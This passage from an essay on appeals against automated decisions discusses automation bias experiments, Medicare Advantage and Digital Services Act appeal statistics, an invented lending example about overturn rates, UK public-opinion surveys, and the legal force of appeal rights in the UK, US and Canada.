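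Some older evidence suggests that people do not always defer blindly to machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. Ignoring a tool is a different problem from obeying it, but judges who do either are not catching its mistakes.

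The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many errors the checks catch.

### What people catch when they check a machine

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had written the AI's answers and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for the task. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but confirming it took some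 specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants got it right.

This is fairly good news for the loan applicant, whose reviewer has to compare a bank statement with a credit file, but less so for someone whose appeal depends on an exception in the lender's rules.

Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer. They accepted more of the AI's errors than the other half did, but they also rejected fewer of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was no worse. An appeals team that requires a written justification for reversing a decision, but none for upholding it, will probably see the same shift. Whether that shift is desirable depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful approval.

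Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only 75 pence. The researchers suggest that people may already have been trying hard and found some of the errors too difficult.

A European Commission experiment came closer to the loan applicant's situation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a loan or a job, 12 times. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals were as likely to follow the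 discriminatory AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The German and Italian professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because some of them overrode its advice to suit their preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The stakes were low because the "borrowers" were playing a game for a few euros, but staff at real lenders have stronger reasons to put the company first.

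EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override the AI and data on their own performance and possible biases. An appeals team could provide such data fairly easily by showing each reviewer how often she upholds decisions that colleagues would reverse.

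Experts can become less accurate by following an AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology specialists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. With a more accurate AI, the corrections would have outnumbered the new errors, so the study is better evidence that experts defer to AI than that its advice harms their accuracy overall. Time pressure didn't make them defer more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger when they did.

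People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. This supports Huq's worry that human reviewers will overturn sound decisions.

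### How far automation bias extends

Huq wrote in 2020 that strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning was lacking. That claim is harder to defend now, but the size of the effect depends heavily on who is checking what. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

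The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An appeals reviewer who does this work every day may therefore do better than Beck's participants, or worse if the software is usually right. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study of recruiters who seemed to be "falling asleep at the wheel". The more experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better. If that holds for appeals, reviewers will become less watchful as the software improves and less likely to catch its remaining errors.

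One remedy is to withhold the software's output when it is likely to be unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm from bad advice but more missed cases (false negatives). Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, prefer to show the output with a warning. They point out that predictions are often least certain for groups with thin credit histories, so withholding them would leave those borrowers with slower and less consistent manual decisions. They accept that a warning may not improve decisions in practice.

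All of these experiments needed cases with known correct answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that without them, it is hard to show that the software wrongly swayed a reviewer. In lending, the correct answers are only partly known, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. This is a large part of why the records of real appeals are so hard to interpret.

### Medicare refusals

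The best American figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. These plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

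Insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures they report to the government don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff. The figures therefore show how an appeal route performs at a very large scale, but not how well people correct machine errors.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the required documents, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse it based on the information it had. The patient still had to wait for treatment that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

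The rates imply roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, which leaves about 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. Those cases were probably weaker on average. But if insurers would have reversed only 8% of them, a tenth of the rate for appealed cases, that would be another 290,000 reversals, about three-quarters of the number won on appeal.

Reversal rates also varied widely between insurers. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the refusals it reconsidered and Centene 95.5%. Centene also refused an unusually large share of requests, so it may be refusing carelessly, reviewing generously or receiving poor paperwork. The reversal rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

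### Platform decisions

Online platforms handle far more appeals than health insurers do. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the law began to apply. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up more recent reports, covering the second half of 2025, and finds that the largest platforms decided 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome and at least partly reversed 39.1% of the decisions. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

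Many of the original decisions weren't fully automated, and it is often impossible to tell which were. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the data eight platforms submitted to the EU's public database with their own reports. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, yet reported making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

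TikTok is the clearest case, since it labelled 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. According to Social Media Today, it made 94.1% of its removals without human review in the first half of 2026. Maynard reports that TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and that 46.2% led to a reversal. This is probably the nearest thing to a large record of appeals against automated decisions, although the figures don't show how closely a person looked at each complaint.

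Complaints came to roughly 6% to 9% of TikTok's decisions in that half-year, depending on which total is used. The company sent 169 million decisions to the database, but its report counts 259 million removals and other measures taken on its own initiative. Even this range is loose, because some complaints will have concerned older decisions or posts that TikTok declined to remove.

Overturn rates depend heavily on the kind of complaint. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions users complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, tested how platforms respond to reports of illegal content. Its internal complaints against unfavourable decisions succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament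 (Arimont, 2026).

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

People who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body. Maynard counts 7,770 such disputes decided in the second half of 2025, of which 85.5% went against the platform, though many of those decisions may have had little to do with the merits of the case.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how default decisions can inflate an overturn rate. The centre, a certified dispute body, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. When its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as reversals would raise the overturn rate to 88%.

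The gap is widest for suspended accounts, the cases most like the courier's. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. Nearly everyone else was due a default decision that the platform was free to ignore. The centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms carry out its decisions, so even users who won after a review may not have got their accounts back.

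### Why a high overturn rate can hide uncorrected errors

An invented example shows how little the overturn rate reveals. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly. Of those wrongly refused, 10% appeal, compared with only 2% of those rightly refused. This is a generous assumption, because it means people are good at telling whether the software got their case wrong.

That gives 80 appeals against wrong refusals and 184 against sound ones. Reviewers correct 60% of the 80 wrong refusals they see, which is 48, and wrongly reverse 5% of the sound ones, which is about 9. The lender can report that it overturned 57 of 264 decisions, or about 22%, even though 752 of the 800 wrong refusals remain uncorrected.

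The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented scenario | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Sound refusals reversed | Overturn rate | Errors still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 264 | 48 | 9 | 22% | 752 |
| Reviewers never make a mistake | 264 | 80 | 0 | 30% | 720 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 528 | 96 | 18 | 22% | 704 |
| Staff review every refusal | 10,000 | 480 | 460 | 9% | 320 |

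Perfect reviewers would correct only 32 more errors, because they would still see only 80 of the 800. Doubling the number of appeals with the same fallible reviewers would correct 48 more. The overturn rate would stay the same, so a regulator who tracked only that rate would miss the improvement.

The overturn rate can also mislead in the other direction. If the lender fixed its software so that only 100 refusals were wrong, reviewers would have few errors to correct and the rate would fall to about 8%. KFF mentions bills in Congress that would penalise insurers when appeals overturn too many of their refusals. An insurer could avoid the penalty more cheaply by rejecting more appeals than by refusing more carefully.

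### Who doesn't appeal

Some people, like the accountant still waiting for a reply, don't know that software has made a decision about them, according to the EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Others know about the decision but don't know that a remedy exists. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports the centre's complaint that dispute bodies like itself are "Europe's best-kept-secret". The centre has an interest in attracting cases, but Maynard's figures support its complaint. People submitted only 14,989 out-of-court disputes in half a year, compared with tens of millions of internal complaints.

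Some people give up because appealing takes effort or seems hopeless, and others fear retaliation, like the courier who worries about losing orders. Huq expected wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their cases. The Medicare records don't include people's income or education, so they don't allow a direct test of this, but they suggest that people don't always pursue the strongest cases.

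In the government's own Medicare programme in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment and supplies, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9%. Perhaps only people with excellent cases appealed about equipment. Many others may also have had winning cases but never appealed. Ambulance companies that carry the same patients repeatedly may have more reason to appeal than a patient waiting for a brace, though this is a guess.

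Appeal rates also differ between insurers. Members of CVS plans, or those acting for them, appealed 19.9% of refusals, compared with 1.6% at Kaiser. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal. Still, a twelvefold difference is hard to explain by patients' temperament, and it suggests that an organisation's procedures affect how many people challenge its decisions.

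Platforms can also discourage complaints, since the DSA lets them stop processing complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million at YouTube. Many were probably deserved. But a person suspended for filing hopeless complaints can still receive a wrong decision later, and then has nowhere to send a valid complaint.

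### What raises take-up

There is little evidence on how to get more people to appeal. People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, but KFF doesn't explain the rise. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it began accepting new kinds of dispute, including those about Instagram and suspended accounts. But the centre attributes its record month to strong engagement from user groups, which is consistent with the argument for letting unions and charities file appeals.

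The centre also wants platforms to mention outside dispute bodies during internal appeals, when users who have just lost are most likely to be interested. A lender could cheaply test whether more people appeal when the refusal letter names the disputed record. Sending letters with and without that detail to randomly chosen applicants, then counting how many in each group appeal and win, would give better evidence than any of the trends above.

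When more people appeal, reviewers receive more weak appeals as well as more strong ones. In the invented example, doubling the number of appeals means reviewers correct 48 more errors, but they also wrongly reverse 18 sound refusals instead of 9. That seems worthwhile unless a wrongful approval does far more harm than a wrongful refusal.

### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Reviewing every refusal automatically would reach people who don't appeal, but the last row of the table shows that it could leave almost as many wrong decisions as before. Reviewers who wrongly reversed just 5% of sound refusals would make 460 new errors while correcting 480 old ones, because sound refusals are so much more common than wrong ones. The lender would pay for 10,000 reviews and reduce wrong decisions only from 800 to 780. The actual result could be worse, since the reviewers, as in a spot check,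 would have no evidence from the applicants.

These numbers illustrate Huq's argument, which is strong against reviewing everything but much weaker against reviewing a well-chosen group. Suppose the lender can identify 1,000 refusals of which 400 are wrong, for example because they rely on a data source that applicants often prove false. The same reviewers would correct 240 of the errors and wrongly reverse 30 of the 600 sound refusals. Asking those applicants for evidence before the review would probably improve both figures.

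Lenders need audits to find such groups. An auditor who draws 500 refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, can estimate how many of all the refusals are wrong, which can't be worked out from an overturn rate. But the auditor has to be more accurate than an ordinary reviewer. With the error rates above, 40 of the 500 refusals would be wrong, and ordinary reviewers would flag 24 of them along with 23 sound ones. Their total of 47 would be close to the true number of errors, but about half of the refusals they flagged would be sound. A good audit therefore has to check the original records and contact some of the people concerned. This is expensive, but it only has to be done for a sample.

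Successful appeals can also point to errors in other people's cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, discusses feedback loops as one way to make the DSA's dispute system more effective. Platforms could already use Appeals Centre Europe's results this way. It disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases it reviewed where they had left up posts reported as hate speech, which suggests that they are applying the rule badly.

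A group remedy would apply such a finding to people who never complained. Suppose 200 of the lender's 800 errors come from one company that misreports payments. At the rates above, 20 of those applicants would appeal and 12 would win. If the lender searched for every refusal based on that company's records, it could reopen the other 188. The search couldn't find the applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital, since nothing in her file distinguishes her from someone who just didn't pay.

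## What the public says about appealing to a human

Few people appeal when an insurer or a platform decides against them, but 65% of the 3,513 UK residents surveyed for *How do people feel about AI?* said that being able to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

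The sample is better than that of most polls. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) surveyed members of a panel that it recruits at random, whereas many online polls rely on people who sign up to take surveys. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 62% of the 5,650 people invited took part, including 222 by telephone. NatCen included extra people on lower incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

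### The wording of the question

The survey asked about eight uses of AI, from cancer scans to driverless cars, and then asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI technologies. Respondents could tick any number of the eight options. Laws and regulations came first with 72%, followed by appeals with 65%, while 61% chose information on how an AI system had made a decision about them.

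*Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes report, gives the wording of each survey option. The option on appeals referred to clear procedures for taking an AI decision to "a human specialist". More human involvement in AI decisions was a separate option, so respondents could distinguish between a person who helps to decide and a person who hears an appeal.

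The two institutes had asked a similar question in a survey of 4,010 adults in Great Britain in late 2022. The 2023 report on that survey, also called *How do people feel about AI?*, gives the wording of the appeals option as "clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision". This option was chosen by 59% of respondents, and 62% chose laws and regulations.

The rise from 59% to 65% is only weak evidence that demand for appeals has grown. The later survey used a different panel, added Northern Ireland, offered eight options instead of seven, and changed "a human" to "a human specialist". The Ada Lovelace Institute treats such comparisons as signs of a trend, not proof of one. The ranking is more informative than the percentages because people can tick as many options as they like. Appeals came second in both surveys.

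Other answers suggest why people might want an appeal. In the 2024 survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The share was higher among people with fewer digital skills (69%) and those on lower incomes (68%), differences that are small but statistically significant. If an organisation accepts appeals only through a website, some of the people most uneasy about automated decisions would struggle to appeal.

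People also worried that software would miss something about them. About 60% had this concern about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 59% about AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. But for loans, 44% thought AI would be less likely than bank staff to discriminate, and 41% thought it would reduce human error.

Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of it assessing loans. Most were therefore giving first reactions to uses they had just learned about from the questionnaire, and few can have tried to appeal such a decision.

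### What the 65% leaves open

The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), describes the 65% as "support for the right to appeal". That goes further than the survey question. The 65% said that appeals procedures would make them more comfortable, and a procedure a company offers voluntarily might do that just as well as a legal right.

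Laws and appeals were also separate options, and none of the eight combined them. Since 72% chose laws and 65% chose appeals, a total of 137%, between 37% and 65% of people must have chosen both. The institutes have published their data, so anyone can calculate the exact overlap. But someone who chose both may have wanted a law against certain uses of facial recognition and been happy to leave appeals to each company.

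The 35% who didn't choose appeals weren't necessarily against them. Some may be uncomfortable with software judging them even if they can appeal, and others may already be comfortable without that option.

The option also combined several things, so a person could tick it because she wanted a clear procedure, a human reviewer or an expert reviewer. The survey didn't offer an appeal to a second AI, so it can't show how many people would have accepted one instead of a human.

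### Opinion on AI laws more generally

The institute ran another poll in late 2025, only about regulation. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reports that 89% of the 1,928 UK adults polled considered it important to regulate AI independently, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Parker mentions no question about appeals. The results she reports mostly concern what regulators should be able to do about AI products, such as halting the use of a harmful one. A country could give its regulator all these powers without giving the loan applicant a way to have a person read her bank statement.

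People on both the left and the right support regulation. Sippy and colleagues divided people in the 2024 survey into thirds by their political views and found that laws and regulations would make 76% of the most left-wing third more comfortable, compared with 70% of the most right-wing third. The chapter doesn't give the same breakdown for appeals.

Other questions produce more cautious answers. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a poll published by the American think tank ITIF, found that 56% of UK respondents thought policymakers should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Mentioning unintended consequences probably encouraged agreement. The Ada Lovelace question has the opposite problem, because it invited people to choose laws without mentioning any drawbacks. The two results are compatible, since a person can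 want laws and still want Parliament to take its time. In the same ITIF poll, 70% wanted to hold AI companies legally accountable for harm.

British opinion may also be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, finds general support for regulating AI but large national differences, with people in China and India often more positive about the technology than people in Britain and the United States. It also finds low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and trust in governments is often not high either. Someone who trusts neither might prefer an appeal to an outside body over one to the lender's own staff, but the British question didn't offer that choice.

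*What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviewed about 30 studies, most of them British, and concluded that people want to be able to appeal decisions made by AI. The review is useful because it includes studies in which people discussed AI at length before giving their views. But it also draws on the 2022 survey, so it is not fully independent confirmation of that survey's result.

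### Choosing between hiring systems

People give nothing up when they tick a box, so this kind of survey can't show how much they value an appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked them to choose which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. To estimate the effect of each feature separately, the researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether the system offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection or an independent audit for bias.

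| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that applicants chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 |
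| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued human review a little over half as much as a large improvement in accuracy. They chose systems that offered it about 58% of the time and systems without it about 42%. They also valued it more than twice as much as a bias audit, which suggests that they would not see Huq's well-calibrated machine as a replacement for an appeal.

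Accuracy mattered much more to people in this experiment than in the British survey. In the survey, only 8% thought an accurate AI decision was more important than an explanation, and 37% wanted humans always to make the decisions and explain them. The job seekers in the experiment cared more than twice as much about cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% as about getting an explanation. Much of the difference may be because a 30% chance of wrongful rejection is easier to imagine than "accuracy" in the abstract.

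Wang and colleagues also tested why people value an appeal. Applicants valued it almost equally at error rates of 10% and 30%, even though three times as many qualified people would need it at the higher rate. This suggests that they want an appeal for more than correcting mistakes. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 percentage points as negligible, and the result for appeals also met a stricter threshold of 3 points.

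They conclude that applicants may value the procedure partly for its own sake, for example because it shows them respect. That fits the procedural justice argument for human review, but the experiment can't establish that this was the reason. Applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes. They may also have counted the attractive features in each column without considering how one affected another, though this is a guess. The lowest error rate was 10%, so the results don't show whether people would still want an appeal from a system that was almost always right.

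The experiment also bears on the European rule that meaningful human involvement in a decision removes the right to a review. Applicants cared about an appeal at least as much when a human was already making the decision, which suggests that they did not see human involvement as a replacement for an appeal. One analysis found that human involvement added 2.5 percentage points to the value of an appeal, while another found no significant difference.

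These choices were hypothetical, made by people who take part in online studies, and appealing had no downside. A real applicant might wait three weeks for a reply and still lose. The job seekers also learned only that a human review was available, not who would do it or how often appeals succeeded.

### Why people prefer a human reviewer

People who can choose their reviewer generally prefer a human to an algorithm. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because people want some control over the result and think a human will be easier to influence. In the paper's online study, people who wanted more control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review.

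Hoping to influence the reviewer can be a good or a bad reason to want a human. A loan applicant may have a bank statement that proves her case, while someone who was correctly refused may hope to influence the reviewer with a sad story, which is what worries Huq. Both would prefer a human, so the preference can't show that human reviewers reach better decisions.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study, which they wrote with Wijenayake, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of review than about who reviewed the decision. A lender that takes two months to provide a human reviewer may therefore please applicants less than one that settles a simple dispute in a day.

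In a 2023 experiment by Yurrita and others about a loan decision, the process seemed fairer to people when the decision could be contested, and also when it was explained. Adding a human supervisor had no such effect. This supports giving people an appeal instead of relying on an employee to supervise the software. The job seekers valued human involvement highly, but in their case a human made the final decision.

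*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an online experiment in which people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness depended more on whether it had decided in their favour than on whether the researchers had described it as strongly biased against particular groups. If a lender asked its customers whether its appeals were fair, their answers might therefore reflect little more than how many of them had won.

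People and organisations that write to governments about AI also tend to ask for human review. The policy submissions analysed in *Conceptualising Contestability* emphasised it, but only a few mentioned problems such as human bias, extra cost or the difficulty of reviewing large numbers of decisions. As in the surveys, this support comes largely from people who weren't weighing human review against its drawbacks.

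### When people prefer the machine

In some experiments, people preferred to leave a decision to software. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendation to an equally accurate human one when they had to delegate the decision completely. Keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the decisions less accurate. If that also happens in appeals, human review could reassure people while leaving more of them with the wrong result.

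Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey experiment that assigned people a human or algorithmic decision-maker, then let them switch. They ended up choosing the algorithm 52.2% of the time, and their choice depended on how the algorithm worked. The full study, *Worse Than Human?* (2022), argues that consumers are more open to algorithms than legal scholars assume, especially when the algorithm has a practical advantage. Because the split was nearly even, the result is better evidence against a general dislike of algorithms than for a strong preference for them.

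In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Wang and colleagues, a majority of Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision. Roughly two in three said they would rather not apply for a job if the employer used AI to help make that decision.

Attitudes can also change with the order of the questions. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the UK. Respondents said how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. Half considered AI first and half considered humans first. People who had already thought about human recruiters saw AI as less problematic, while those who had started with AI became more critical of humans.

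The announcement doesn't give the size of these effects, and the survey asked about the original decision, not an appeal. The survey is still a reason to be cautious about the British figures, because British respondents answered a long series of questions about AI before the one about appeals. Fewer might have wanted a "human specialist" if the questionnaire had started with questions about biased judges and overworked benefits staff.

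All of this is compatible with a preference for human review. A borrower may be happy for software to approve her loan within seconds, and still want a person to review a refusal so that she has someone to persuade. British law now offers roughly this combination.

### How far a preference justifies a law

In a democracy, the case for a law is stronger if most people want what it would provide. *Worse Than Human?* argues that policymakers must take consumers' views into account, even if regulators end up overriding them, because democratic legitimacy requires it and because those views affect how well a policy works. That seems right, but it applies whether the public is for or against a policy. If the 65% were the main reason for a right to appeal, a later survey showing that people had come to trust AI would be a reason to abolish that right, even though someone with a false missed payment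 on her credit file would need it just as much as before.

If people want an appeal because they expect a human to catch the software's mistakes, their support isn't evidence that reviewers can do so, and lawmakers should look at how well reviewers actually perform. The experiments on human checking showed that people catch typing errors fairly reliably but miss most errors that require an understanding of the rules.

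If people want an appeal because it treats them with respect, there is a case for offering one even when the software is very accurate. But the job seekers preferred systems with a human review although they knew nothing about its quality, so a company might win almost as much goodwill with a token review as with a real one. Public opinion therefore supports some kind of appeal, but the rules about evidence, authority and time to read the file need a different justification.

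Low awareness is a better reason for the law to require the kind of appeal people want. If borrowers knew which lenders offered a good appeal, they could choose those lenders, and the others would have a reason to improve. But only 24% of people in the UK had heard of AI assessing loans, and hardly anyone compares appeals procedures before applying for a loan. Job seekers have even less choice. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it, so an employer could not learn of their doubts by counting applications.

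A survey could measure support for a binding duty much more directly. It could describe a case where software refuses someone a loan, then ask whether lenders should have to provide a human review by law, should decide for themselves, or should not provide one. Researchers could tell some respondents, chosen at random, that the duty would add £5 to the cost of every loan, and tell others that the reviewer would be a second AI. The answers would show whether people want the law to guarantee an appeal, what they would pay for it, and how much their support depends on the reviewer being human.

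## Voluntary promises and legal duties

Suppose two lenders put the same sentence on their websites: "If our software refuses you, you can ask a person to review the decision." One is in Ireland, where the GDPR requires the review. The other is in a country with no such law and offers the review because its managers think customers like it. Both could use the same form, the same kind of reviewer and the same waiting time. An applicant would notice a difference only if something went wrong, for instance if reviews became expensive and the managers wanted to stop offering them.

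Four questions show how firmly a promise of this kind binds the organisation that makes it:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. Who can enforce it?
3. What follows a breach?
4. Who can withdraw it?

A rule can bind someone without helping the person who was refused, so asking only whether it is "binding" can mislead. A treaty binds states but gives an applicant no claim against her bank, and an instruction to civil servants may bind them without letting a claimant enforce it.

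### A lender's own policy

The second lender has made a voluntary commitment. If it ignores an appeal, the applicant can complain to the lender, write a bad review or go elsewhere. She probably can't sue for breach of contract, because the lender turned her down and so they have no contract. A courier is in a stronger position because he already has an agreement with the delivery app. If it promises a human review before the app closes an account, he may be able to enforce that promise like any other term.

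Consumer law gives some promises a little more force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public statements deceive consumers, and a lender that advertised human reviews but never carried them out would risk such action. But the offence would be the deception, so the lender could comply by deleting the promise from its website, and later applicants would then have no appeal.

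Some companies make their promises harder to withdraw. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust, so it can't punish an unwelcome ruling by stopping the next payment. It has also promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, though it still decides which kinds of cases the board may hear.

A voluntary policy can also offer more than the law requires. The accountant whose recruiter read his CV carefully but relied on the same false entry in the register has no right to a review under Article 22. An employer could still offer him a review by letting any rejected candidate send in a correction, without waiting for a new law.

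### Government principles in London and Washington

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI regulation with five principles, including contestability and redress. Under this principle, people should be able, where appropriate, to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm. The government expected existing regulators to apply the principle in their own fields and to encourage companies to make complaint routes easy to find. It said this approach would not, at that stage, create new rights or routes to redress.

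The loan applicant could not have used the principle against her lender, because the white paper addressed regulators, and even they had no legal duty to follow it. The government had considered later requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles, but in February 2024 it kept the approach non-statutory and asked regulators to publish their plans. Her right in Britain today comes from data protection law, which already existed in 2023.

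The American example, since withdrawn, went further. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which also had five principles. Under the principle on human alternatives, people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly consider and fix a problem. Despite its title, the Blueprint created no rights, and it stated that it was non-binding and did not constitute government policy.

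In March 2024 the White House budget office turned part of the idea into instructions for federal agencies. If an agency's use of AI affected people's rights, the agency had to provide human consideration and remedies, and in some cases an opt-out, or stop using the system. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those instructions on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website.

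The human appeal lasted longer than the Blueprint. A replacement memo in April 2025 dropped the opt-out but still told agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Two administrations that disagreed about most AI policy both asked agencies for a human appeal, which suggests the idea has some support across American politics, though only for the government's own decisions. Both memos were instructions within the executive branch, so a later administration could replace the current one just as quickly.

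### Canada's rules for its own departments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a more durable instrument of this type. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government runs, issued it in 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so a department can't avoid it just by having an employee approve the system's decisions.

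Departments must assess each system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where the effects are hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The amount of human involvement therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which avoids the rigid European choice between involving a person in every significant decision and offering an appeal afterwards.

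The directive is weaker on appeals. A department must tell people about any recourse available to them, but the directive does not create an appeal where a programme has none. A person refused employment insurance, for example, can ask for reconsideration and then go to a tribunal because a statute gives her that right.

If a department breaks the directive, the main consequences are internal, such as orders to correct the problem or limits on the department's authority. A claimant can ask a court to review the decision, and the judge may consider the directive when deciding what fair treatment required. But the claimant would be relying more on the general law of fair procedure than on the directive. The Treasury Board can amend or cancel the directive without a vote in Parliament.

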